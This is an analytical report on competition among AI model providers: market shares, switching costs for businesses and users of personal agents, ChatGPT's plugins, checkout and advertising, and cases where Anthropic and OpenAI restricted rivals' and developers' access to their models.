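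In the PYMNTS survey, 66% of respondents used ChatGPT to plan travel and 57% used Gemini, so between 23% and 57% used both. But using both protects a hotel from a gatekeeper only if people check both for the same trip, and these figures include people who used ChatGPT for one trip and Gemini for another.

PYMNTS has interpreted its surveys as evidence both for and against users staying with one provider. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that among 840 users of AI platforms, 83% had used ChatGPT and 48% had used Gemini. PYMNTS infers that most people start with one tool instead of trying several, but by these figures at least 31% must have used both.

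### New leaders, same group

The leading provider's share can change without a change in which providers compete. Fideres, an economic consultancy, sees signs of consolidation because the combined share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rose from around 85% in 2025 to roughly 91% in 2026. Its only source is a statistics page on the website Command Linux.

Momentic's figures show a similar rise, from 88% in May 2025 to 93% in October 2026, but the rise is misleading because it counts Claude in both months. Claude has since taken third place, but in May 2025 DeepSeek was in the top three instead, and those three assistants already had 93%. The combined share of the top three has therefore not grown.

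Use has become much less concentrated among Momentic's seven assistants. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of every competitor's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index for these assistants fell from about 6,350 in May 2025 to about 3,970 in October 2026. That is still well above 1,800, the threshold over which the 2023 US merger guidelines count a market as highly concentrated.

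Which assistants count as the leaders also depends on the measure. Claude is third by website visits, but Huang reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek took nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026. Blacker puts Grok at 15% of daily app users in January 2026. Momentic also leaves out Meta AI, which has more than twice as many American users as Claude.

Users gain as the gap between the largest assistants narrows, because each now has a serious rival. A company that needs to appear in assistants still has to deal with the same few providers, and its bargaining position improves only if the same people use more than one of them.

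### Which models businesses pay for

Menlo Ventures has published the most widely quoted figures for business use of model APIs. Menlo invests in Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*).

| Share of the business API market (Menlo's estimates) | End of 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 25% | 27% |
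| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 32% | 40% |
| Google | not given | not given | 20% | 21% |

The 2024 figures appear in Willison (2024), and the mid-2025 figures come directly from Menlo Ventures. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the mid-2025 figures measure usage and the end-of-2025 figures measure spending. The mid-2025 survey covered just over 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*). If each figure were a simple proportion of 150 answers, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, as large as Anthropic's lead at the time. OpenAI's fall from 50%, however, is too large to be sampling error.

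OpenAI leads in a survey by a rival investor, a16z. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* reports that OpenAI takes about 56% of large companies' spending and that 44% of companies use Anthropic's models in production. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each investor's survey favours a company it part-owns. The samples also differ, because Menlo included start-ups, which write a lot of software and may lean towards Claude for that reason. Both surveys found Anthropic and Google gaining at OpenAI's expense.

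API figures also leave out applications, which received more than half of companies' AI spending in 2025, according to Menlo Ventures (2025). Techzine's *ChatGPT still dominates, but Gemini and Claude are gaining ground* (2026) reports that Claude has a share of only 8.6% among business users, compared with 14.4% for Gemini, based on data from software that tracks working time.

As with consumers, the market leader changed but the group of leading providers stayed the same. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had 77% of the API market in mid-2025 and 88% at the end of the year. An app developer unhappy with one could switch to another, but all three sell their own applications.

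### What a change costs a business

OpenAI could have lost half its share without losing any customers. Suppose businesses spend $100 million on model APIs one year, half of it with OpenAI, and $300 million the next. If every existing customer stays and spends the same as before, but OpenAI wins only $30 million of the $200 million in new spending, it ends up with $80 million, and its share falls from 50% to 27%.

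Most teams seem to stay with their provider from year to year. Tully and colleagues found that only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing provider. In Menlo's 2024 survey, companies' reasons for changing included security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%). Some had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available.

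Many companies use more than one provider. a16z cites a panel by the data firm Yipit of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, in which around 85% use OpenAI and nearly 55% use Anthropic. At least 40% must therefore use both, or about three quarters of Anthropic's customers. Asoni and colleagues also found that most organisations use several models. A company with two suppliers has already approved both and trained some staff on each, so it can move work between them faster than a company with one supplier can move to a new one.

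The more work a company has to move, the more it costs to switch providers. Suppose a company has 40 automated tasks, such as sorting invoices, and an engineer who costs $600 a day needs two days to rewrite and retest the instructions for each. Moving them all costs $48,000. If the company has 400 such tasks two years later, moving them costs $480,000, even if the models are no more different than before. Fideres compares this to SAP's business software, which companies could replace easily enough if not for years of customisation and staff training.

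Connectors built on the open MCP standard carry over to a new model, which makes switching providers easier. AI can also do much of the rewriting that switching requires. Fideres accepts that models good enough at converting workflows from one system to another would weaken lock-in. Models now look likely to do this well for instructions and code, since coding agents often finish tasks that would take a person a day. They are less likely to take over the checking, because a bank that spent months testing one model's loan summaries will want to test the new model's too.

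Contracts can make switching providers harder or easier. A company that has committed to a year's spending with one provider in exchange for a discount will lose money if it leaves early. A company that buys through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud service may be able to change models under the same contract, because both resell models from several developers.

### Memory, linked accounts and personal agents

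Someone who uses an assistant only to answer questions can leave it with almost no difficulty, but a personal agent is harder to leave because it works through accounts its owner has linked and may act without asking each time.

OpenAI launched a personal agent called Dots in September 2026. It can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. On 2 December OpenAI opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in October that Meta's agent, Muse, reached more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada in its first month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is under 1% of the number who use ChatGPT each week, and it includes people who set Muse up but didn't keep using it. Both products are too new to show how many users stay.

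Memory is the easiest part to move. OpenAI lets users download their chat history as a file that another assistant can read. Anthropic suggests a simpler method, in which people moving to Claude ask their old assistant to write out what it remembers and paste the text into Claude. This carries over facts such as that a person is vegan and hates early flights, but not what the old assistant had picked up without writing it down, such as which kinds of hotel the person tends to reject. European privacy law gives people a right to a portable copy of data they provided, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company inferred from it.

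Linked accounts do not transfer to a new agent. When a person gives Dots access to a calendar, the calendar service grants that permission to OpenAI, and Meta cannot use it. Someone who switches agents has to sign in to each service again and approve the new one. Muse users who switch would also have to enter their passwords again, since Meta keeps them in its own secure storage.

Standing permissions are rules such as "pay any bill under $100 without asking me". MCP does not cover them, so a user who switches providers has to set them up again. Typing them takes minutes, but most people would want to watch a new agent for a few weeks before letting it pay bills unsupervised.

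Suppose a user who switches agents spends an hour re-linking a dozen accounts, another rewriting the rules, and four more over the first month checking the new agent's work. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, switching costs $120. If the rival agent is worth $5 a month more to the user, switching takes two years to pay off. The old provider could make its agent nearly $5 a month worse than the rival's and still keep a user who doesn't plan two years ahead.

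Using two agents is also less practical than using two chatbots. A person can ask ChatGPT and Gemini the same question and compare the answers, but would not want two agents to both pay the gas bill. So the 20% who use several assistants may be a poor guide to how people will use agents. Someone might still give work email to one agent and shopping to another, but shops would then have to deal with the shopping agent.

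Agents could also make it easier to leave a provider. A new agent with access to the user's browser could open the old agent's settings, copy the rules and guide the user through each sign-in. The old provider could block the new agent, as Amazon has blocked shopping agents. Providers have a clear reason to build tools that import from rivals but little reason to make their own exports complete, so exports are likely to stay incomplete unless a law requires otherwise.

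## Do software companies have to be available inside AI assistants?

Most people who use ChatGPT in a given week do not open Gemini, so a company that wants to reach them through an assistant has to deal with OpenAI. But it may not need an assistant to reach them, since most customers still know other ways to find a hotel or a shop. ChatGPT's web search can also mention a company that has done nothing to appear there. Companies can do more by sending OpenAI a feed of their products, building a plugin or buying an advertisement. OpenAI has encouraged this since 2023, and companies' response is the best evidence so far of how much power a provider gains from being the interface between users and software.

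### From the GPT Store to an app directory

OpenAI first let ChatGPT use outside services in March 2023, through an early kind of plugin that it withdrew about a year later. In January 2024 it opened the GPT Store, a collection of customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, that people could make by writing instructions and uploading files. OpenAI said people had already made more than three million GPTs. It promised to pay American makers according to how much people used their GPTs, and that spring it began testing payments with a small group. Most GPTs were easy to copy, and established companies could ignore the store without losing much.

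In October 2025 OpenAI tried again with apps that could show a map or a playlist inside the conversation. At the launch, Sam Altman, the chief executive, described GPTs as something the company had tried. Willison, who live-blogged the event, noticed that no one mentioned the original plugins. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) lists Booking.com, Expedia, Spotify and Zillow among the first partners. Axios' *OpenAI's push to make ChatGPT the new OS* (2025) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, hoped the product would become a "sort of operating system" in which people spent much of their time. In December OpenAI opened a directory of apps and let any developer submit one.

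By March 2026 ChatGPT's app directory had more than 300 integrations, but few people were using them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026), which drew on interviews with app makers, reported that the apps were hard to find and that partners had limited what the apps could do. According to PYMNTS's summary of the article, *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*, the apps had sent partners little traffic. Some partners also complained of slow approval and of getting little data on how people used their apps. OpenAI acknowledged that developers' experience needed to improve.

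Small developers seem to have fared worse. In *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that their app got about 50 users a day. The developer estimated that the app suited requests from 5 million people a week, so it reached about one in 14,000 of them. It later fell to one or two users a day. Several others in the thread had also seen almost no traffic, though disappointed developers are more likely to post than satisfied ones.

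OpenAI has since rebuilt the system. In September 2026 it let developers give their plugins (its current name for these apps) a permanent place in ChatGPT's sidebar. It also began changing how it ranks and recommends plugins in the directory and in conversations, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026). OpenAI's personal agent, Dots, can now reach more than 4,000 applications through plugins. That is a large increase in supply, but it doesn't show how many people use the plugins, and few partners publish the share of their sales that comes through ChatGPT.

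### What happened to checkout

Instant Checkout, a payment feature that OpenAI launched in September 2025 and later dropped, tested whether sellers would let an assistant handle the sale. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced that American Etsy sellers could use it immediately and that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, would follow. Five months later, Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through any AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

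Shoppers were also reluctant, researching products in ChatGPT but buying them elsewhere. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reports that under 1% bought through the button, compared with an industry average of 3% to 4%. The comparison is rough, because someone who asks ChatGPT about running shoes may be further from a purchase than someone already on a shoe shop's website.

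Walmart tried OpenAI's Instant Checkout, then replaced it with its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. This let Walmart keep control of the transaction and the customer data, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns ChatGPT Into a Platform Play*. OpenAI conceded in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version of its checkout had not been flexible enough, and it let merchants use their own checkouts.

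Game makers such as Zynga accepted Facebook's compulsory payment system and its 30% fee because their players were on Facebook. OpenAI offered an optional one for what it called a small fee, and most sellers did not use it. OpenAI could not have imposed Facebook's terms in 2025 or early 2026. It may be able to later, if people get used to buying through ChatGPT Wallet.

### Why partners hold back

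The hotel groups Radisson and Motel 6 both joined ChatGPT in the same week of July 2026. Radisson's app covers more than 1,000 hotels and Motel 6's plugin nearly 1,500 (Constantin, 2026, *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*). Both send guests to the hotel group's own website to book and pay, though Radisson plans to add booking inside the chat later. Customers may not miss in-chat booking yet, since only 9% of people want AI to buy for them, according to research by Accenture, the consultancy that built Radisson's app.

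A hotel that takes a booking on its own site can sign the guest up to its loyalty scheme, offer breakfast and write to the guest directly the next year. These extras can be worth more than they seem. Suppose a shop's website persuades one in three shoe buyers to add socks, which earn the shop $3. If a sale is completed in the chat without that suggestion, the shop earns $1 less on average, before any fee from the assistant's provider.

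Software companies may also worry about access to data. OpenAI's rules bar a plugin from collecting or reconstructing the whole conversation. This protects users' privacy, but it also means a hotel cannot learn why a traveler chose a competitor.

Hotels nevertheless have a reason to join that booking sites lack. Booking sites commonly charge hotels about 15%, or $22.50 on a $150 room. If ChatGPT sends the guest straight to the hotel's website, the hotel avoids that commission, and it would still save $12.50 if OpenAI charged $10 for the referral. An assistant may therefore gain power over hotels by offering them a cheaper way to reach guests, and booking sites would bear most of the loss.

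Limiting a plugin's functions also protects a company if ChatGPT's terms get worse, because it can leave if its customers still visit its own website. The limits put the company at a greater disadvantage when competitors don't impose them. For example, a hotel chain that allows booking inside the chat may win guests from one that sends them elsewhere to book.

### The published rules and what they leave out

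OpenAI publishes detailed rules for plugins but much less about how it applies them.

| Matter | What OpenAI publishes | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A plugin must offer something that ChatGPT lacks. OpenAI may remove a plugin that it later finds in breach of its rules. | How strictly reviewers apply the test, especially when OpenAI adds a similar function of its own |
| Ranking | Signals include the conversation, past use of the plugin and the user's preferences. Descriptions may not tell the model to prefer one plugin over another. | The weight of each signal, and how often the model passed over a suitable plugin |
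| Data | A plugin may request only what the task requires. | What usage figures partners can expect to receive |
| Fees | A plugin may not add a surcharge for ChatGPT users. | What OpenAI will charge in future, particularly for digital goods |

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT plugins treat software companies worse than shops. A shop may offer physical goods to new customers through its plugin. A design program may let existing subscribers use the features they have paid for and explain that another feature needs a higher plan, but it may not start a subscription, promote an upgrade or link to a page where the user could buy one. A company that sells software subscriptions therefore has to find most of its new customers elsewhere, which limits how much it gains from ChatGPT and how much it can come to depend on it. OpenAI has been considering ways to sell digital goods since at least December 2025,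 according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

The ban on surcharges costs companies nothing while OpenAI takes no fee. If OpenAI began to charge $1 per booking, a service with 1,000 bookings a month, 300 of them through ChatGPT, would owe $300 a month. It could not add the dollar to the ChatGPT bookings. It could absorb the fee or raise every price by 30 cents, in which case people who did not book through ChatGPT would pay 70% of it. The rule protects ChatGPT's users from paying extra, but it would also hide OpenAI's fee from them. OpenAI does allow temporary discounts elsewhere, so a company has some room to steer customers to its own site.

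### How assistants choose

An AI assistant may not use a service even when it is listed and connected. For *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), the travel publication Skift connected Booking.com, Expedia and the tour-booking service Viator to ChatGPT. Each time, ChatGPT first replied that it could not use the app, then used it after more prompting. Claude used its connected travel services with little trouble. The test was small, and ChatGPT has changed since July.

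OpenAI had no obvious reason to sabotage its own partners, so the failures were probably technical. But a technical failure and a deliberate demotion by OpenAI would cause the same drop in traffic, so a travel company that loses bookings can't tell which has happened without a record of when the assistant considered its plugin.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models shop in a mock online store for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, varying the products' positions, prices and labels. The models often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored the rest, and updating a model could change which products it bought most. Models from different companies favoured different positions on the page, but the models tended to avoid products labelled "sponsored". Sellers could also increase their share of purchases by rewording their product descriptions.

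These results come from 2025 models choosing among products, so they may not apply to how today's assistants choose among plugins. They do suggest that a provider can harm a seller unintentionally. A shop could suddenly lose half the sales it gets through an assistant because the provider released a better model, and the provider might not know why either.

### Advertising inside ChatGPT

OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is only about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. Some advertising agencies were complaining in August that the ads were not producing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run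 campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports.

ChatGPT's ad system uses a language model to infer what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and advertisers then compete in an auction for the placement (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). Advertisers can now buy through two outside companies, Magnite and PubMatic, but OpenAI still decides which ads appear and where (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels*, 2026). Because plugins may not carry advertising, only OpenAI can sell ads inside ChatGPT.

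Far more companies have bought ads than built plugins. An ad is cheaper to make, and it sends customers to the advertiser's website, so the advertiser keeps the customer relationship that plugin makers worry about losing.

OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if it keeps that promise, companies could end up having to buy ads to reach its users. Suppose ChatGPT recommends one kayaking company and shows a competitor's ad below the answer. The first company may have to buy its own ad to keep customers it would otherwise have gotten from the answer for free. Companies already bid on their own names on search engines so that competitors' ads don't appear first.

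### What access is worth to a booking service

Suppose a booking service earns $5 per booking and gets 300 bookings a month from people who can find it only through one assistant. Losing access would cost it $1,500 a month, so it would pay any fee below that. If half of those people would find the service another way, it would lose only 150 bookings, and access would be worth $750 a month. If the assistant brought in only three bookings a month, access would be worth at most $15. The low traffic that partners reported in March 2026 suggests that many were closer to the last case.

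These figures are upper limits. The provider could demand almost the full amount from a service as easy to replace as the kitchenware shop, but less from one with the only listings for a popular island.

A company may have to pay to be in an AI assistant even if all its customers could reach it directly. Suppose two similar services each get 300 bookings a month from people who use the assistant, and those people would book directly if neither service were in it. If only one service joins, it takes 100 bookings a month from the other, worth $500. Each service will therefore pay up to $500 a month to avoid being the one left out. Once both have joined, each still gets 300 bookings a month but now pays a monthly fee.

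A provider that controls the only route to buyers can also make everyone worse off except itself. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who sets a price and an intermediary who then adds its own charge. For example, suppose the most a visitor would pay for a hotel room is equally likely to be any amount up to $200, and filling an empty room costs the hotel nothing. If the hotel sells directly, its best price is $100. Half the visitors book, and the hotel earns an average of $50 per visitor.

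With the intermediary, the hotel still does best by charging $100, and the intermediary does best by adding $50. At $150, only a quarter of visitors book. The hotel's earnings fall to $25 per visitor and the intermediary gets $12.50, so together they earn less than the hotel did alone, and guests pay more.

Liu and colleagues prove that the seller can end up with almost nothing under some patterns of demand. Under stricter assumptions about demand, a seller who commits to a price first keeps at least a fixed fraction of what it would have earned without the intermediary. In their model, the seller can reach buyers only through the intermediary. This fits the 300 people who can find the booking service only through the assistant, but not the other 700 customers.

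### Who needs whom in business software

Workplace software is in a stronger position than a booking service because the assistant needs the records it holds. An assistant that prepares a salesperson for a meeting is of little use if it cannot read the client's file. Salesforce (2025), whose software stores such files for many large companies, agreed to let users search them from ChatGPT. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Sales, which connects to more than 20 workplace applications, including Salesforce and its competitor HubSpot (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Links ChatGPT for Sales to More Than 20 Business Apps*, 2026).

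The software's owner decides how much the assistant may read. In May 2025, Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, changed its API terms to stop outside companies from copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models. It also announced that commercial apps outside its own marketplace would be limited to one request a minute when reading a conversation's history, with up to 15 messages per request. At that rate, reading a million messages takes about 46 days.

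Slack said the change protected customers' data. It also weakened companies such as Glean, which build a searchable index of everything a business has written and so compete with Salesforce's own AI products. Later in 2025, Slack introduced a search API that lets approved partners look up messages as needed, without building their own index. Partners can still answer a question about last week's meeting, but Slack can end their access at any time.

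Model providers also compete for a place inside this software. In August 2026, Salesforce made Claude the default model in Slack and in Agentforce, its product for building agents, according to a secondhand account by Tunguz, a venture investor. Ten months earlier, Salesforce had announced an expanded partnership with OpenAI. It still works with OpenAI, and its software is sold in the marketplace for business customers that OpenAI opened in September. A software company that can make two providers compete for its business, and whose customers mostly accept the default it picks, has more bargaining power than the providers for now.

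The assistant could still weaken Salesforce by making its screens unnecessary. Companies like Salesforce usually charge for each employee with an account. Suppose a client pays $150 a month for each of 100 employees, 40 of whom only look things up. If a colleague's assistant can send those 40 the same facts in a weekly summary, the client may cancel their accounts, costing Salesforce $6,000 a month. Salesforce could respond by charging for each request an assistant makes. The client would probably pay, since moving ten years of sales records to another system costs far more than a few thousand dollars.

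Software companies are more exposed when customers can move nearly everything they keep in the software. In September 2026 OpenAI added its own programs for documents, spreadsheets and slides to ChatGPT, along with a shared storage area called Space. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, sees them as replacements for Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. Shipper found that an agent edits OpenAI's documents much faster than Google Docs, which it has to edit through the browser. OpenAI therefore gains an advantage over Google Docs without slowing it down or hiding it.

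OpenAI also gives smaller software companies reasons to work with it. Business customers can spend part of the money they have already committed to OpenAI on products in its marketplace, which had more than 30 partners at launch, including the legal app Harvey. A law firm with $50,000 left on its contract could buy Harvey without a new budget, while a competitor outside the marketplace would have to persuade the firm to spend more. OpenAI has not announced that it will take a share of revenue as the phone app stores do, according to *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式* (張, 2026).

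OpenAI's "Sign in with ChatGPT" feature lets subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in about 15 outside products. The product's maker no longer pays for the model requests that the allowance covers. But the allowance works only with OpenAI's models, so a maker that switched to Claude would have to start paying for those requests again. Notion, which competes with OpenAI's new document editor, is one of the products that accept the allowance.

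## Have model providers used access to their models against rivals?

Since mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted several competitors' use of their models or announced that they would. Nearly all the public cases involve AI coding tools, where providers compete most directly with their customers. These cases are the best available test of how much power providers have over the independent apps they supply.

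### What the contracts forbid

The three leading providers all restrict competitors in their standard terms. Anthropic's restriction is the broadest, judging by the clauses that Brookings quotes.

| Provider | What the clause forbids | Does it cover a legal app that trains no model of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Using its services to build a competing product or service, or to train a competing model, without its approval | Yes, if Anthropic also sells a legal product |
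| Google | Using its developer services to develop models that compete with them | No |
| OpenAI | Using its models' output to develop models that compete with OpenAI | No |

Brookings reads all three clauses as allowing providers to disconnect competing apps. That reading fits Anthropic's clause better than Google's or OpenAI's, which concern building models. Anthropic hasn't applied its clause literally, since it still sells Claude to Cursor, which competes with Claude Code. But because Anthropic can grant or refuse approval as it likes, developers cannot tell from the contract whether their apps will lose access.

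The rules about models are meant to prevent distillation, in which a company collects a model's answers to many questions and trains another model to reproduce them. At two cents an answer, a million answers cost $20,000, far less than the original model cost to train, so a provider has a real reason to worry about how paying customers use the answers.

The same rules can make it harder for an app to leave its provider. A legal app that has bought a million contract summaries might want to train a cheap model on them and stop paying the provider. It can probably do this if the new model only sorts documents by type, but a model that writes summaries for other law firms might count as a competitor.

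### Windsurf

In spring 2025 OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf, the coding app with Claude as its default model, for about $3 billion. On 3 June Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of the capacity Windsurf bought directly for Claude 3.5 and 3.7, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had offered to pay for all of it. (Brookings dates the cut-off to April, when the takeover talks became public.)

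Windsurf rented some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, stopped offering Claude to free users, and let developers connect their own Anthropic accounts. It also offered Google's Gemini at a discount. Windsurf kept working, but with less capacity for Claude, which many of its customers preferred.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. Brookings suspects another motive, because Anthropic was then trying to sell Claude Code to the same programmers and businesses.

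Later events help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI's planned takeover of Windsurf collapsed in July, reportedly over Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Google hired Mohan and some of the staff and licensed Windsurf's technology for about $2.4 billion. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company, and Windsurf regained full access to Claude almost immediately.

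The expected sale to OpenAI explains both why Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access and why it restored access under Cognition. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code after the change of owner, so if Anthropic had mainly wanted to protect Claude Code, it would have had as much reason to refuse access as before. Anthropic's shortage of capacity is also unlikely to have ended in six weeks.

Anthropic did not punish Windsurf for competing with Claude Code, which is partly reassuring for other developers. But Windsurf lost most of its supply of Claude models in less than a week because of an expected sale that never happened. A start-up that hopes to be bought by one provider may have to plan for losing access to the others' models.

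### OpenAI and xAI as customers of Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude. While preparing to launch GPT-5, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models in coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had also broken its terms by using its coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry, and that it still let Anthropic use its API.

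Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Later that month the two companies published results from safety tests of each other's models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 within a week of losing access to Claude, so the cut-off did not visibly delay the launch.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked Elon Musk's xAI from using Claude, which its staff had been accessing through Cursor. According to Brookings, xAI was using Cursor to help train and test its own model. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that Cursor had described the block as a new Anthropic policy towards all its major competitors. Wu expected staff to be less productive for a time, but thought the loss would push xAI to build its own coding products.

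Neither cut-off took a product away from the public. OpenAI and xAI could build their own models and lost only a tool that their engineers liked. The xAI case matters more to independent apps because Anthropic enforced its policy inside Cursor. Cursor had to turn away one of its own customers to satisfy its supplier, and it could not offer Claude to every AI company.

The policy is also hard to enforce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted in an interview that the company was not perfect at stopping competitors from using its models internally. Blocking a company's accounts does little to stop its engineers from signing up on their own.

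### Claude subscriptions in outside tools

Anthropic sells Claude by usage, through its API, and by monthly subscription. Subscribers to its most expensive plan, at $200 a month, could get far more use out of Claude Code than the same money would buy through the API. Some outside tools let people sign in with these subscriptions and use Claude at the same discount, partly by imitating Claude Code's requests.

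Anthropic blocked the practice without warning on 9 January 2026. It said the imitation broke its terms, and that the tools produced unusual traffic and made faults hard to trace. Users of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had to pay API prices to keep using Claude. OpenAI soon allowed its own subscribers to use their plans in OpenCode.

In April Anthropic gave subscribers less than a day's notice that their plans would no longer cover use in outside agents such as OpenClaw. Subscribers could still pay for that use separately. Anthropic said it had not designed subscriptions for such heavy, continuous use. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, complained that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own product before locking out open-source tools.

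Anthropic's cost argument is plausible. If an ordinary subscriber pays $200 a month and uses capacity that costs Anthropic $100, while a subscriber whose agent works through the night pays the same but uses $600 worth, each agent user cancels the profit from four ordinary subscribers. Charging agent users for what they use solves this problem without excluding them from Claude.

But the price difference also gives Claude Code an advantage. An outside developer whose users pay API prices has to persuade them to spend perhaps several times what Anthropic charges for a subscription that includes Claude Code. Anthropic could cap the use of continuous agents equally, whoever made them, which would deal with the strain on its capacity and let outside tools compete on quality.

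### A weaker model, at first without notice

The clearest public example of a hidden restriction came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, which draws on reporting by The Information, says that Anthropic quietly reduced the model's performance when customers used it to build their own AI software or hardware. After a public backlash, Anthropic promised to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model, but it did not remove the limit.

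Anthropic said the limit was meant to stop foreign adversaries and rival AI laboratories from using Claude to improve their own technology. Developers worried that it might also affect ordinary AI features in apps, and suspected that Anthropic wanted to keep its best technology for its own products. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, had predicted in April that only the companies that make the best models would eventually have access to them. Casado is on Cursor's board, so he has a stake in the issue.

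A hidden limit is worse for a developer than an open refusal, because the developer may blame its own software and spend weeks looking for a fault. Hidden limits are also hard to detect. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of a developer's test tasks and a limit lowers this to 77%. The developer would need to run about 1,500 tasks with the limit and 1,500 without it to be reasonably sure the drop was not due to chance.

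The limit applied to a type of work, whereas the Windsurf cut-off applied to one company. This fits Anthropic's explanation, since a rule about AI development should affect a university as much as a competitor. To find out whether the limit also favoured Anthropic's products, someone would have to give the same tasks to Claude Code and to an outside tool running on the same model. If both got the weaker model, the limit would not have helped Claude Code against other coding apps, though it would still have helped Anthropic against other laboratories.

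### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November and said it would not provide future models, including its forthcoming Astra. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

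OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, according to The State of AI. OpenAI also argued that it had a greater responsibility for how customers used its models as the models became more capable.

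The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed and much longer than Windsurf had received. Developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own API accounts at standard prices. Constantin points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers did not help Cursor, because they protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider drops them.

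The cut-off never took effect because OpenAI extended access when the deadline came. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the deal has stronger rules on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Cursor went without OpenAI's newest models for about three months at most.

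Several explanations fit these events. The market research firm IDC (2026) saw the withdrawal as a competitive move that would strengthen OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, by removing a leading alternative. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* described it as an escalation of the feud between OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk, who had lost a lawsuit against OpenAI in May. If the feud was the reason, the withdrawal would be a poor guide to how OpenAI treats other developers.

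The reversal is consistent with OpenAI's own explanation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams. If OpenAI feared copying, better controls on output would have removed much of its reason to leave. But OpenAI could also have threatened to leave to get better terms from SpaceX. The price and the new rules would help show which explanation is right, but both are secret.

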